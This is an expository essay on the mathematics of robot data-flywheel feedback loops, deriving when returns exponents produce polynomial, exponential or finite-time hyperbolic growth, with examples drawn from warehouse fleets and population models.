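# When a loop of robots, data and capability grows to infinity in finite time: the conditions on returns exponents

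## The loop from fleet to data to production, and the kinds of growth it can produce

In a feedback loop, a change in one quantity sets off a chain of effects that later changes the same quantity again. Robotics has such a loop, which roboticists often call a data flywheel. Robots at work record what they sense and do, and engineers use these records to train better control software. The better software makes each robot more useful, and useful robots earn the money and orders that pay for more robots, which then record more data.

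How fast the loop grows depends on a few numbers that measure how strongly each link responds to the one before it. If the responses are weak, the loop keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. At one exact strength, the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. Above that strength, the percentage rate keeps rising and the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Physicists have applied the same equations to human population, and economists have applied them to long-run economic output. Much of the mathematics is therefore already worked out, though some of its earlier applications are famous failures.

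### A warehouse fleet and the quantities that describe it

Warehouse robots are a convenient first case because one company, Amazon, runs the whole loop. It calls itself the world's largest manufacturer and operator of mobile robots, and has announced that it has deployed its one millionth, in a network of more than 300 facilities. The robots drive under shelves of goods and carry them to workers, or take parcels to the right chute. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes neural networks that learn from the logged movements of hundreds of thousands of these robots to forecast where each will go next and where traffic will jam. The engineers hope to use the forecasts for routing and scheduling. Amazon says the system improved the fleet's travel time by 10%, though this is the company's figure for its own product.

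A mathematical model of this loop has to distinguish stocks from flows. A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of robots in service this morning. A *flow* is an amount per unit of time, such as the number of robots a factory builds in a year. Stocks change only through flows, so the fleet grows through production and shrinks through retirement. The total number of robots ever delivered is easy to mistake for the size of the fleet, but it counts only production and overstates the fleet once old robots retire.

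The loop has two stocks. The fleet, F, is the number of robots in service. The data stock, D, is the useful experience the fleet has gathered so far, for example in robot-years. The word "useful" matters because the raw log can be far larger than the data used for training. The largest training set in *DeepFleet* held about 5 million robot-hours, which a million robots working without a break would produce in five hours. Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* puts Amazon's navigation records at billions of hours. The published models therefore learned from well under 1% of the raw log, and measuring D by the size of the log would overstate their training data by a factor of several hundred.

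The remaining quantity is capability, C, which measures how well the robots work. It has no natural unit. It could be jobs per hour, the share of tasks done correctly, or the average running time between failures, and the mathematics has no meaning until a scale is chosen.

A *returns exponent* is the percentage rise in an output when its input rises by 1%. Doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41 if the exponent is 0.5, by 2 if it is 1, and by 4 if it is 2. The loop has three such exponents: *a* for the effect of fleet size on data flow, *b* for the effect of data stock on capability, and *c* for the effect of capability on robot production.

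### The basic model

Writing D' and F' for the yearly rates of change of D and F, the loop becomes three short equations:

D' = k1 F^a

C = k2 D^b

F' = k3 C^c

The exponents determine the kind of growth, while the constants k1, k2 and k3 set the units and the pace, and so affect when things happen.

The data equation assumes that all useful data comes from the fleet and that only the fleet's size matters. If every robot adds the same amount, a equals 1. If a thousand robots drive the same aisles and record the same turns, the thousandth adds little, and a falls below 1. In principle, a could also exceed 1, because some events happen only in large fleets. *DeepFleet* describes congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves that emerge when hundreds of robots interact, which a small fleet can't record. The equation leaves out data from simulation, human demonstrators and the internet. It also assumes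 that a robot-hour is equally informative however much data has already been collected, and that data never goes out of date.

The capability equation assumes that data alone raises capability immediately. In practice, making use of more data also takes computing power and a large enough model. When the *DeepFleet* engineers trained networks of several sizes on the same amount of data, the larger ones had lower prediction error. For one design, they found that the best model size and the best dataset size both grow as a power of the computation used, over a hundredfold range. Extrapolating, they estimated that a network of about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) would need about 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor traffic. This power law relates data to computation rather than to capability, so it can't be used to set b. Prediction error is also only an indirect measure of how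 well a warehouse runs.

A much smaller experiment shows how the capability equation can fail. Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, put one wheeled robot with an arm in a university library for two weeks to photograph shelves of mostly Chinese, Japanese and Korean books. A vision-language model (a network that takes images and produces text) named the books, software checked the names against the library's catalogue, and the 5,019 of 8,232 labelled images that passed became training data for the same model. On 71 held-out, hand-labelled images, accuracy rose from 32% to 71.8%. Most of the gain came from the first hour and a half of data, after which accuracy levelled off. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, but a power of D eventually will, so on this scale b can describe only part of the curve.

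That library loop also did not include the production equation, since the team began and ended with one robot. This equation is the least secure link in the loop. It assumes that more capable robots cause more robots to be built, and it ignores wear, demand, the price of parts and the time a factory takes to expand. Even the sign of c is open to argument. If better routing cuts travel time by 10%, a warehouse with a fixed number of parcels needs fewer robots. Capability raises production only where cheaper or better robot work creates enough new work to outweigh that saving. The equation also assumes that existing robots don't help build new ones, which fits present-day manufacturing. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) call this "Direct" production and distinguish it from the hypothetical case in which robots help to make robots.

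The strength of the route from data to production, given by the product of b and c, does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Each exponent alone means little unless the scale is known. Suppose that one engineer measures capability as C and another as C². The second engineer will find a b twice as large, since C² responds twice as strongly to data, and a c half as large, so the product is the same for both.

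Substituting the capability equation into the production equation eliminates C, so F' is a constant times D raised to the power bc. This leaves two stocks, F and D, each of which drives the growth of the other.

### One stock that feeds itself

A pair of coupled equations is easier to follow after a single one, so let x stand for one stock that drives its own growth:

x' = k x^n

The exponent n summarizes the whole loop in one number. The next section shows how a, b and c combine to determine the kind of growth, and why the test is whether their product exceeds one.

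Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g = k x^(n−1). Everything follows from the power n−1. If n is below 1, g falls as x grows. If n equals 1, g never changes. If n is above 1, g rises with every addition to x. Write x0 for the starting size and g0 for the starting growth rate, so that g0 = k x0^(n−1). To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side, as dx/x^n = k dt, and integrate from the start to time t. For any n other than 1 the result is

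x = x0 [1 + (1 − n) g0 t]^(1/(1−n))

and for n = 1 it is the exponential, x = x0 e^(g0 t).

When n is below 1, the bracket grows linearly with time, and x grows as a power of time. The stock grows linearly when n = 0, and eventually as the square of time when n = 0.5 and the fifth power when n = 0.8. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, tabulates many such cases, including an exponent of 0.999, which gives growth as the thousandth power of time. Even that is eventually overtaken by an exponential. The stock never levels off in this range, and its absolute growth may speed up, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

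This example uses a starting growth rate of 50% a year, compounded continuously, so a steady 50% would make the stock 65% larger after one year. That rate is high, but people do consider rates close to it. Zaccone and colleagues work with a scenario of ten thousand humanoid robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050, which would need steady exponential growth of about 46% a year. The numbers below give the stock as a multiple of its starting size for three values of n.

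| Years | n = 0.8 | n = 1 | n = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

The three loops begin at the same size and speed and differ only by 0.2 in an exponent. After a year they are four or five percentage points apart, a gap that any noise in the count of robots would hide. After five years the largest is about four times the smallest, and after nine years it is about four thousand times the smallest.

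### The date of the blowup

For n above 1 the bracket in the solution shrinks with time, as 1 − (n − 1) g0 t. The stock is that bracket raised to a negative power, so when the bracket reaches zero, x passes every finite value. That happens at

t* = 1/((n − 1) g0)

Growth of this form is hyperbolic. It reaches infinity on a finite date, which is called a *finite-time blowup*. With n = 1.2 and g0 = 0.5, the formula gives a blowup after 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 years.

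The time to blowup, t*, depends on the current growth rate and on how far n exceeds 1. At 50% a year, the blowup is two years away if n is 2, twenty years away if n is 1.1, and forty if n is 1.05. Near 1, then, a small error in n moves the date by decades. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the same result for AI systems that design their successors. He assumes an exponent of 2 and a growth rate of about 46% a year, based on processor speeds that double every 18 months. As an illustration, he calculates a blowup 2.16 years after the machines take over the design work. With the same growth rate and n = 1.2, the wait would be almost eleven years.

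The formula holds from any starting moment, so it gives the time remaining at any point. In the example, the growth rate has risen from 50% to 100% a year by year five, so 1/(0.2 × 1) = 5 years remain. By year nine the rate is 500% a year and one year remains.

When n = 1.2, x first doubles after 1.29 years. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(n−1), here 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The second takes 1.13 years and the third 0.98. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 7.5 years. The next ten take less than two years, and the ten after that take less than six months. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, in this case exactly ten years, so x doubles infinitely many times before t*. When n = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years, and when n = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

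Ord retells a 1985 version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that speeds up computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the whole series finishes after four years. Halving the doubling time at each step corresponds to n = 2. Whether a physical process can really keep halving its cycle time is a serious question for factories as much as for research. The equation x' = k x^n assumes it can, because it lets every gain feed back instantly.

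Random shocks also make the date of the explosion uncertain. Kendiukhov added noise to his equation with n = 2 and simulated it many times. Without noise, the stock blew up after 25 periods. With noise, it blew up anywhere between about 25 and 200 periods, and in some runs it did not blow up within the 200 periods simulated. He also found that strong noise can make hyperbolic growth look exponential, so n might be above 1 even if the single historical record of a fleet's growth looks exponential.

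### The logistic curve

Real growth usually meets a limit, which none of the three cases so far contains. The simplest way to add one is to take the exponential equation and subtract a term that starts out negligible:

x' = kx − kx²/K

When x is far below K, the subtracted term hardly matters and growth is exponential. When x reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The result is the logistic curve, an S shape that flattens at the ceiling K.

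The early part of a logistic curve can mislead forecasters because it looks almost exponential. If k is 50% a year and the ceiling is a thousand times the starting size, the logistic stock multiplies by 12.0 in five years, against 12.2 for the pure exponential. After nine years the multiples are 83 and 90. The difference becomes obvious only around year 14, when the logistic stock passes half the ceiling. By year 20 the logistic stock has almost stopped growing at 957 times its starting size, while the exponential has passed 22,000 times.

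Zaccone and colleagues compared such curves on their humanoid scenario. They forced each curve through the 2025 and 2050 figures and checked it against the points between. The exponential was typically off by a factor of seven and the logistic by a factor of about 1.6, while a more flexible law of their own came within a few per cent. The points come from a Morgan Stanley adoption scenario for the United States, which they rescaled to the world, so the comparison ranks the curves against one bank's forecast and is little evidence of how robots will spread. Their best-fitting curve bends near 2050 but is still growing at nearly 10% a year then, and they warn against taking the bend for a ceiling at a billion robots.

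Hyperbolic growth can also run into a ceiling. If the loop with n = 1.2 has a ceiling at 100,000 times its starting size, with a correction of the same kind, the ceiling has no visible effect for most of the rise. The loop follows the pure hyperbola almost exactly until it has grown a thousandfold, and it reaches half the ceiling at about year nine.

### What an infinite value in a model means

No factory can produce infinitely many robots, so an equation that blows up at t* must stop describing the world at some time before t*. Ord, who writes about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, doubts that anyone working on such models believes that the quantity will go to infinity. Defenders of these models claim that the curve fits some long part of the path better than equally simple rivals and helps to explain why growth is speeding up. Physicists likewise treat infinities as signs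 of where some effect that the model omits has to take over. Kendiukhov makes a similar case and quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

The share of the path a model covers before it fails depends on whether one measures the path in years or in size. In the running example, the equation could break down a year before t* and still have been right across a 100,000-fold increase in size. An exponential at 50% a year would need 23 years to grow that much.

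The date of the best-known forecast of this kind has just passed. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted in *Doomsday* that human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted an equation of the form x' = k x^n, with n close to 2, to 24 population estimates from the beginning of the first century to 1958. For n = 2, t* is one divided by the initial growth rate, so a blowup 66 years ahead corresponds to growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, and the rate had to double by 1993 and keep rising.

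The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the equation's publication, according to the biologist Joel Cohen in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The article wrongly calls the model exponential; an exponential does not reach infinity in finite time. The population total nevertheless stayed close to the curve for another three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population fell behind it in about 1993, though Willms has population still ahead of schedule in 1994. By 2025 the equation required growth of more than 50% a year, while growth was about 0.9% in the United Nations projection that Zaccone and colleagues use.

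Von Foerster's forecast of a date failed, but his equation was still useful because it described more than two centuries of population history. When his paper came out, Time reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* refits the history with data up to 2023 and still finds a hyperbolic stretch that begins around 1700, with an extrapolated blowup in 2030. Applying the method to robots is risky because the population totals still looked right for thirty years after the process driving the acceleration had stopped. Growth rates give earlier warning.

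Some infinities are harmless, and here the scale for capability matters again. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. As a machine approaches perfect reliability, its mean time between failures goes to infinity, while the share of tasks that it completes correctly just arrives at 100%. A blowup on the first scale and a modest arrival on the second can describe the same event. Physicists have a name for a singularity that disappears when one measures differently, a coordinate singularity. (Taking the logarithm of a scale does not remove one, since the logarithm of an unbounded quantity also has no bound.)

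So C could pass every finite value at some date without anything impossible happening. F and D are different because they count machines and hours of work, which cannot be infinite in any units. If C on such a scale did run off to infinity while F' = k3 C^c still held with a positive c, the production equation would imply that a factory could build infinitely many robots a year just because it had a perfectly reliable design. The factory would still need steel and customers, so on that scale c would have to fall towards zero well before t*, and the blowup in C would leave the fleet at an ordinary finite size.

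## Why the product of the exponents must exceed one

Doubling the robot fleet multiplies the data flow by 2^a. Each later link in the loop raises its input to a further power, and the exponents multiply, so robot production grows by a factor of 2^(abc). If abc is above one, production more than doubles when the fleet doubles, so the fleet's percentage growth rate rises. If abc is below one, the growth rate falls.

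This argument leaves out the time it takes for data to accumulate. Production depends on the whole stock of data, most of which a smaller fleet gathered earlier. The full derivation includes this accumulation and gives the same condition. It also gives the speed of the blowup, which the shortcut gets wrong.

### From two equations to one

Once capability has dropped out, the basic model is

F' = D^p

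D' = F^q

with p = bc and q = a. The constants are missing because a suitable choice of units for robots, data and time makes both of them equal to one. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dF/dD = D^p / F^q

Now collect the F terms on one side, as F^q dF = D^p dD, and integrate:

F^(q+1)/(q+1) = D^(p+1)/(p+1) + E

The starting values fix the number E, which never changes afterwards. Nothing in the basic model removes a robot or a record, so both stocks keep growing and E eventually becomes negligible beside the other two terms. From then on, whatever the starting values, the fleet stays close to a fixed multiple of D^((p+1)/(q+1)), a relation called the *limiting path*. The step is standard. *Blow-up of solutions for weakly coupled systems of complex Ginzburg-Landau equations* (Fujiwara, Ikeda and Wakasugi, 2017) proves the conserved relation for any positive p and q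 with a product above one, and credits the result to the mathematician Mochizuki.

Putting the limiting path into the data equation leaves a single stock that feeds itself:

D' = constant × D^(q(p+1)/(q+1))

Growth of this kind reaches infinity in finite time when the exponent exceeds one, which requires q(p+1) > q+1. Subtracting q from both sides leaves pq > 1, and since pq = abc, this is the product condition abc > 1. Eliminating D instead of F gives the fleet equation, F' = constant × F^(p(q+1)/(p+1)), which leads to the same condition.

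The product abc therefore lies on the same side of one as the exponent n in the single-stock equation x' = k x^n, but further from one. With p = 1.5 and q = 1, the product is 1.5, while n is 1.2 for the fleet and 1.25 for the data.

### How fast the stocks run away

A single stock with exponent n grows as (t* − t)^(−1/(n−1)) as the blowup date t* approaches. For the fleet, n − 1 equals (pq − 1)/(p + 1), and for the data stock it equals (pq − 1)/(q + 1). So

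F grows as (t* − t)^(−(p+1)/(pq−1))

D grows as (t* − t)^(−(q+1)/(pq−1))

The closer the product is to one, the larger both powers become. The fleet and the stock of data reach infinity on the same date, because a fleet that stayed finite would supply only a finite amount of data by then, and finite data would support only finite production.

Ghoul, Nguyen and Zaag (2017) give the exact solution, including its coefficients, in *Blowup solutions for a reaction-diffusion system with exponential nonlinearities*. For p = 1.5 and q = 1, it is F = 1600/(t* − t)^5 and D = 400/(t* − t)^4. Differentiating confirms this. The rate of change of F is 8000/(t* − t)^6, which equals D^1.5 because 400^1.5 = 8000. The rate of change of D is 1600/(t* − t)^5, which equals F.

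### Three values of c

If every robot adds the same amount of useful data (a = 1) and capability rises with the square root of the data stock (b = 0.5), the kind of growth depends on c. The table shows the fleet as a multiple of its starting size, for loops that start on their limiting paths with the fleet growing at 50% a year.

| | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product abc | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
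| Fleet grows as | the cube of time | an exponential | (t* − t)^−5 |
| Data stock grows as | the fourth power of time | an exponential | (t* − t)^−4 |
| Fleet after 5 years | 6.2 | 12.2 | 32 |
| Fleet after 9 years | 15.6 | 90 | 100,000 |
| Fleet after 10 years | 19 | 148 | no finite value |

With c = 3, the fleet's growth rate on this path is 5/(t* − t), so a growth rate of 0.5 per year puts the blowup ten years away. The loop reproduces the n = 1.2 example from the previous section.

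After five years, that loop's fleet is 32 times its starting size and its data stock 16 times. Production is proportional to the data stock to the power 1.5, so it has risen 64-fold, twice as much as the fleet, and the fleet's growth rate has doubled to 100% a year. The data flow has risen 32-fold, twice as much as the data stock, so the data's growth rate has doubled too. From here the loop repeats the same growth at twice the speed, and the next 32-fold increase in the fleet takes two and a half years instead of five.

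With c = 1, the same reasoning implies that the fleet's growth slows. After six years the fleet is 8 times its starting size and the data stock 16 times. Production depends on the square root of the data, so it is only 4 times its starting level, and the fleet's growth rate has fallen from 50% to 25%.

With c = 2, production keeps pace with the fleet and the growth rate never changes. Economists call this a knife edge, since any error in an exponent would make the growth rate rise or fall over time. Small departures from a pure power law matter here as well. Ord tests any growth law x' = f(x) by integrating 1/f(x), which gives the total time x takes to grow without limit. If that time is finite, there is a blowup. For x' = x log x the time is infinite, and x grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date.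 A robot loop with a product of exactly one could grow this way if some link had a slight extra bonus for size. This case is very narrow, though, because a product that exceeds one by any fixed amount, however small, gives a blowup in these equations.

### Adding or removing a stock

The basic model lets data pile up and makes capability follow the pile instantly. There are other reasonable ways to set up the loop. Engineers might train only on last month's records because the warehouse layout keeps changing, in which case the data flow matters and the old stock is useless. Or the data stock might set how quickly engineers improve the robots, so that capability itself accumulates: C' = D^b instead of C = D^b. (In that version b is the exponent from data to the yearly improvement, which is a different measurement from the b of the basic model.)

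The threshold is abc = 1 in every case. A stock that fills twice as fast for the same length of time ends up twice as large, so accumulation is a link with a returns exponent of exactly one. Adding or removing such a link therefore doesn't change the product of the exponents.

The speed of growth does change with what accumulates. When only the data flow counts, C = (D')^b, and the three equations reduce to F' = F^(abc), so the product abc is the exponent n. When capability accumulates, the loop has three stocks, and the fleet grows as (t* − t)^(−(1+c+bc)/(abc−1)). The table is again for a = 1 and b = 0.5, and for a fleet that grows at 50% a year today and is on its limiting path.

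| Route from data to capability | Fleet when c = 3 | Time to blowup | Fleet when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow sets capability | (t* − t)^−2 | 4 years | square of time |
| Data stock sets capability | (t* − t)^−5 | 10 years | cube of time |
| Data stock sets the yearly gain in capability | (t* − t)^−11 | 22 years | fifth power of time |

The three-stock entry is less obvious than the others, but substitution confirms it. With c = 3, suppose F, D and C grow as the powers −11, −10 and −4 of the time remaining. Their rates of change then grow as the powers −12, −11 and −5, which match C³, F and the square root of D, as the equations require. *Lifespan of solutions for a weakly coupled system of semilinear heat equations* (2017), also by Fujiwara, Ikeda and Wakasugi, gives the formula for such a cycle of any length. Its theorems are for exponents of at least one, so they do not cover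 b = 0.5, although the algebra carries over.

Each extra stock brings the loop closer to exponential growth. It delays the blowup when the product is above one, and makes the loop grow as a higher power of time when the product is below one. Even if we knew that a fleet was growing at 50% a year and that abc was 1.5, our estimate of the time to blowup could be wrong by a factor of five if we didn't know whether data and capability accumulate.

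### What moves the date

The constants in the equations affect when growth becomes infinite, but they can't affect whether it does so in finite time, because a change of units removes them and leaves the exponents unchanged.

For loops on their limiting paths with c = 3, the time to blowup is proportional to the production constant to the power −0.4, the data constant to the power −0.6 and the present fleet to the power −0.2. Doubling the number of robots built at each level of capability would cut a ten-year wait to 7.6 years. Doubling the data each robot collects would cut it to 6.6 years, and doubling the fleet to 8.7. With a fleet a thousandth as large, the wait would be only about four times as long. Fujiwara and colleagues' upper bound on blowup time for two stocks contains the same powers, but it is loose. It gives about 17 years for the running example, where the exact answer is ten.

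Many real loops would start away from the limiting path, and then the fleet's growth rate alone does not determine the blowup date. With c = 3 again and the fleet growing at 50% a year, the data archive on the limiting path equals two and a half years of work by the present fleet. If the archive equals only one year of work, it would double in a year at the present pace, production soon speeds up, and the blowup comes after about six years. If a long history of data collection has left an archive worth ten years of the present fleet's work, new data adds only 10% a year, and the wait is about 21 years. (These figures come from eliminating F with the conserved relation and adding up the time spent at each size of D.) In the six-year case the fleet is within about 2% of the limiting relation by the time the archive has quadrupled. The loop thus approaches the limiting proportions quickly, but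 its starting proportions still shift the blowup date by years.

Whether growth becomes infinite in finite time depends only on whether the product of the exponents exceeds one. If it does, even one robot with an empty archive is enough, and the starting values affect only the date. This is because the model leaves out wear. Once robots retire, a fleet can be too small to replace itself, so the starting values also affect whether growth becomes infinite.

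Starting values can also matter in models without wear if each stock feeds its own growth. *Multi-order asymptotic expansion of blow-up solutions for autonomous ODEs. I* (2022) includes an example, a pair of equations due to Ishiwata and Yazaki. In one case, each stock grows in proportion to its own cube times the other stock, and every positive start leads to blow-up. If the two stocks start out equal, both grow to infinity as the time remaining to the power −1/3. If they start out unequal, the larger one grows to infinity as the time remaining to the power −1/2, and the smaller one stays finite. Starting values cannot have this effect in the robot loop, because each stock grows only through the other.

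### What mathematicians have proved about such cycles

The product condition comes from work on combustion. Escobedo and Herrero (1991), in *Boundedness and blow up for a semilinear reaction-diffusion system*, studied two quantities, such as two components of a burning mixture, that diffuse through space as heat does. Each produces the other at a rate given by a power of its own concentration. Without diffusion, the equations are exactly F' = D^p and D' = F^q. They proved that for any positive exponents with pq at most one, and any bounded starting values, no solution reaches infinity in finite time. If the starting values are the same everywhere, diffusion has no effect, so the robot loop is a special case of their theorem.

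Even when pq exceeds one, diffusion can keep growth bounded. Escobedo and Herrero found that every nonzero start explodes if (γ + 1)/(pq − 1) is at least N/2, where γ is the larger of the two exponents p and q, and N is the number of dimensions of space. If the ratio is smaller, some starts explode and others stay bounded. In three dimensions, N/2 is 1.5. Exponents of 1.5 and 1 give a ratio of 5, so every nonzero start explodes, while exponents of 2 and 2 give a ratio of 1, so some starts stay bounded.

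The stronger reaction is the one that can fail to ignite, because the square of a small concentration is very small. A reactant that starts out thin can therefore spread out before the reaction gets going. Robots don't diffuse, but they do retire, and any steady loss can have a similar effect on a loop with high exponents.

Later work extended the threshold to longer cycles. Rencławowicz (1998), in *Global existence and blow up of solutions*, treated three quantities in a ring, again with any positive exponents. She proved that no solution blows up if the product of the three exponents is at most one. If the product is above one, every nonzero start blows up when the largest of three numbers computed from the exponents is at least N/2. This result covers the version of the robot loop in which capability accumulates, even with an exponent as low as b = 0.5. *Global existence and blow-up for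 a completely coupled Fujita type system* (2000) extends the ring to any number of quantities. Rencławowicz (2000), in *Blow up, global existence and growth rate estimates in nonlinear parabolic systems*, treats systems in which every quantity can affect every other, so several feedback loops can run at once.

*On strongly monotone solutions of a class of cyclic systems* (Jaroš and Kusano, 2014) analyses rings of equations whose exponents multiply to less than one, with constants that drift roughly as powers of time. Drifting constants are closer to a real industry, in which sensors and motors may get cheaper every year for reasons unconnected with the fleet. They can make a loop below the threshold grow faster, but they can't make it reach infinity in finite time as long as the constants themselves stay finite.

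These theorems all assume that the links follow power laws, and the threshold depends on that assumption. Ghoul and colleagues studied the corresponding system with exponential links, which models two mixed solid fuels that heat each other, and constructed solutions that blow up for all positive values of the two coefficients. If doubling the data stock squared a factory's output, for instance, there would be no product condition to meet. The proofs establish what follows from the exponents in a given set of equations, but whether robots, data and factories obey such equations is an empirical question.

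### Strong links, weak links and a modest b

Because only the product of the exponents determines whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, one strong link can make up for two weak ones. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, any c above 2.9 is enough. But a link with an exponent of zero makes the product zero, however strong the other links are. If a shortage of some part fixes the number of robots built each year, then c is zero and more data won't help.

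A product only slightly above one also means a long wait for the blowup. In the running example with c = 3, lowering a from 1 to 0.7 reduces the product from 1.5 to 1.05, which is still above one. At 50% growth a year on the limiting path, this moves the blowup from ten years away to a hundred. Lowering a to 0.6 reduces the product to 0.9, and the blowup no longer happens. At 50% growth, robots will multiply explosively within a few decades only if the product is comfortably above one.

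Requiring the exponents to sum to more than one would be a much easier test to pass, and it is the correct test in some related models. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) model self-improving AI systems in which each gain in capability is proportional to powers of computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency. They find that a singularity requires the exponents on computing power and efficiency to sum to more than one. Ord describes a similar case from the economics of research, where the growth of technology depends on both the number of researchers and the existing level of technology. If AI systems do the research, both inputs rise in proportion to the technology, so their exponents add.

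These models multiply their inputs together in a single equation, but in the robot loop each link depends only on the one before it. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and c = 1, the exponents add up to 2.3, yet the fleet grows more slowly than the square of time.

A modest b makes the product condition hard to meet. If b is 0.3 and a is 1, then c must be above 3.3. Ten times as much data then roughly doubles capability, and this doubling must raise robot production more than tenfold. Production might respond that strongly for a while, such as when robots first become cheaper than the people or machines that now do the work and a small improvement opens up a large market. It is harder to see why each further doubling should have the same effect.

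Measuring capability on another scale does not make the condition easier to meet, because the product bc stays the same. If every robot adds the same amount of useful data, the loop grows to infinity in finite time only if doubling the data stock more than doubles the number of robots built per year. If each extra robot adds less new data than the one before, doubling the data stock has to increase production by even more.

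This condition is demanding because, in the basic model, a larger fleet can raise production only through the data it generates. In F' = D^p, even robots that earn money or work in robot factories affect production only through the data they record. The condition changes considerably if the fleet also contributes directly to its own production.

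## What changes when the fleet helps to build the fleet

If robots work in robot factories, or earn money that pays for more robots, the existing fleet enters the production equation directly:

F' = F^m D^(bc)

D' = F^a

The new exponent m is the *own-returns exponent*, the percentage by which robot production rises when the fleet grows by 1% and the data stock stays the same. Setting m = 0 gives the basic model.

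### The condition m + abc > 1

The fleet's percentage growth rate is now F^(m−1) D^(bc), and its two factors pull in opposite directions. When the fleet grows by 1%, its direct contribution to production rises by only m per cent, which lowers the growth rate by 1 − m per cent. Meanwhile the larger fleet gathers more data. If growth is steady, the data stock rises by a per cent for each 1% on the fleet, and this lifts production by abc per cent. The growth rate therefore rises when abc is larger than 1 − m, or

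m + abc > 1

The product condition is the special case m = 0.

For the exact condition, divide the two equations and integrate, as in the basic model:

F^(a+1−m)/(a+1−m) = D^(bc+1)/(bc+1) + E

This holds for any m below a + 1. On the limiting path, F' is then proportional to F^n with

n = 1 + (m + abc − 1)/(1 + bc)

So n exceeds one exactly when m + abc does.

At m = 1 the fleet would grow exponentially even if its data were useless, since doubling the number of robots would double the rate at which they build more. Any positive abc then makes the loop blow up in finite time. If m exceeds 1, the fleet blows up even without the data. If m is below 1, blowup requires abc to exceed 1 − m.

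### What m measures

Economists often describe production with a formula that multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to one. Doubling every input then doubles the output. If the fleet supplies inputs whose powers add up to m, and everything else stays fixed, production rises with fleet size F as F^m. With m = 0.8, doubling the fleet multiplies production by 1.74 rather than 2, because the inputs that did not double have powers adding up to 0.2. In a competitive market, each input's power equals its share of costs, so a robot factory's accounts give a first estimate of m.

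The share m covers the robots on the assembly line and steel from mines that robots work. It also covers anything the fleet's earnings can buy, provided that suppliers can make more of it at about the same price. The remaining 1 − m covers inputs that do not expand with the fleet, such as skilled engineers' time, land, or a mineral that comes from a few mines.

At present, the fleet contributes to its own growth mainly through its earnings, because robots do little of the work of making robots. Suppose each robot earns a fixed sum every year, its owner spends a constant share of that sum on new robots, and a new robot has a fixed price. Production is then proportional to the fleet, so m equals 1 even if people assemble every machine. A small fleet may be close to this case if its motors and steel come from large world markets.

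Earnings per robot will not stay fixed for long, though, because owners have to lower the price of robot work to find work for more robots. If a 1% price cut brings in ε% more work, total earnings rise in proportion to the amount of work raised to the power 1 − 1/ε. This exponent, m, is 0.8 if ε is 5 and 0.5 if ε is 2.

This calculation also implies that c equals m if C measures work done per robot-hour. A robot that becomes twice as capable then contributes as much as two old ones, so F' depends on the product CF. The condition becomes m(1 + ab) > 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, m must exceed two-thirds, which requires an ε above 3. A higher c is possible if the data improves the whole factory, for instance through a robot design that needs less steel and less assembly time. The examples below take c = 1, so that capability multiplies the output of all inputs, which overstates its effect for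 a fleet that contributes only its labour.

### Data that the archive already contains

The basic model also assumes that a robot-hour is as informative in the tenth year as in the first. To relax this, let the flow of useful data shrink as the stock grows:

D' = F^a D^(−v)

With a novelty exponent v of 1, a robot-hour yields half as much new data once the stock of data has doubled. The exponent v covers duplication of data already in the stock, as when a robot repeats last year's trips. Duplication between robots that work at the same time is already covered by the exponent a. Ord describes the same two effects in the economics of research, where scientists who work at the same time "step on toes" and later scientists find ideas partly "fished out".

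AI research offers examples of the second kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already taken some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from web training data. In this paper too, the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers the returns that could produce a finite-time singularity.

Multiplying the new data equation by D^v shows what v does. The left side becomes D^v D', so D^(1+v) accumulates in the way that D did before. The useful stock is therefore the raw experience raised to the power 1/(1+v), which for v = 1 is its square root. Dividing b by 1 + v in the old condition gives the new one:

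m + abc/(1+v) > 1

This equivalence makes it possible to count the same effect twice. An engineer who fits a curve to robot performance against total robot-hours will get an exponent that already includes the falling novelty of the data. That exponent estimates b/(1 + v), so dividing it by 1 + v again would make the loop look weaker than it is.

The table uses a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, with the fleet growing at 50% a year today on its limiting path.

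| m | v | m + abc/(1+v) | Fleet grows as | Time to blowup | Fleet after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | (t* − t)^−3 | 6 years | 216 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.3 | (t* − t)^−5 | 10 years | 32 |
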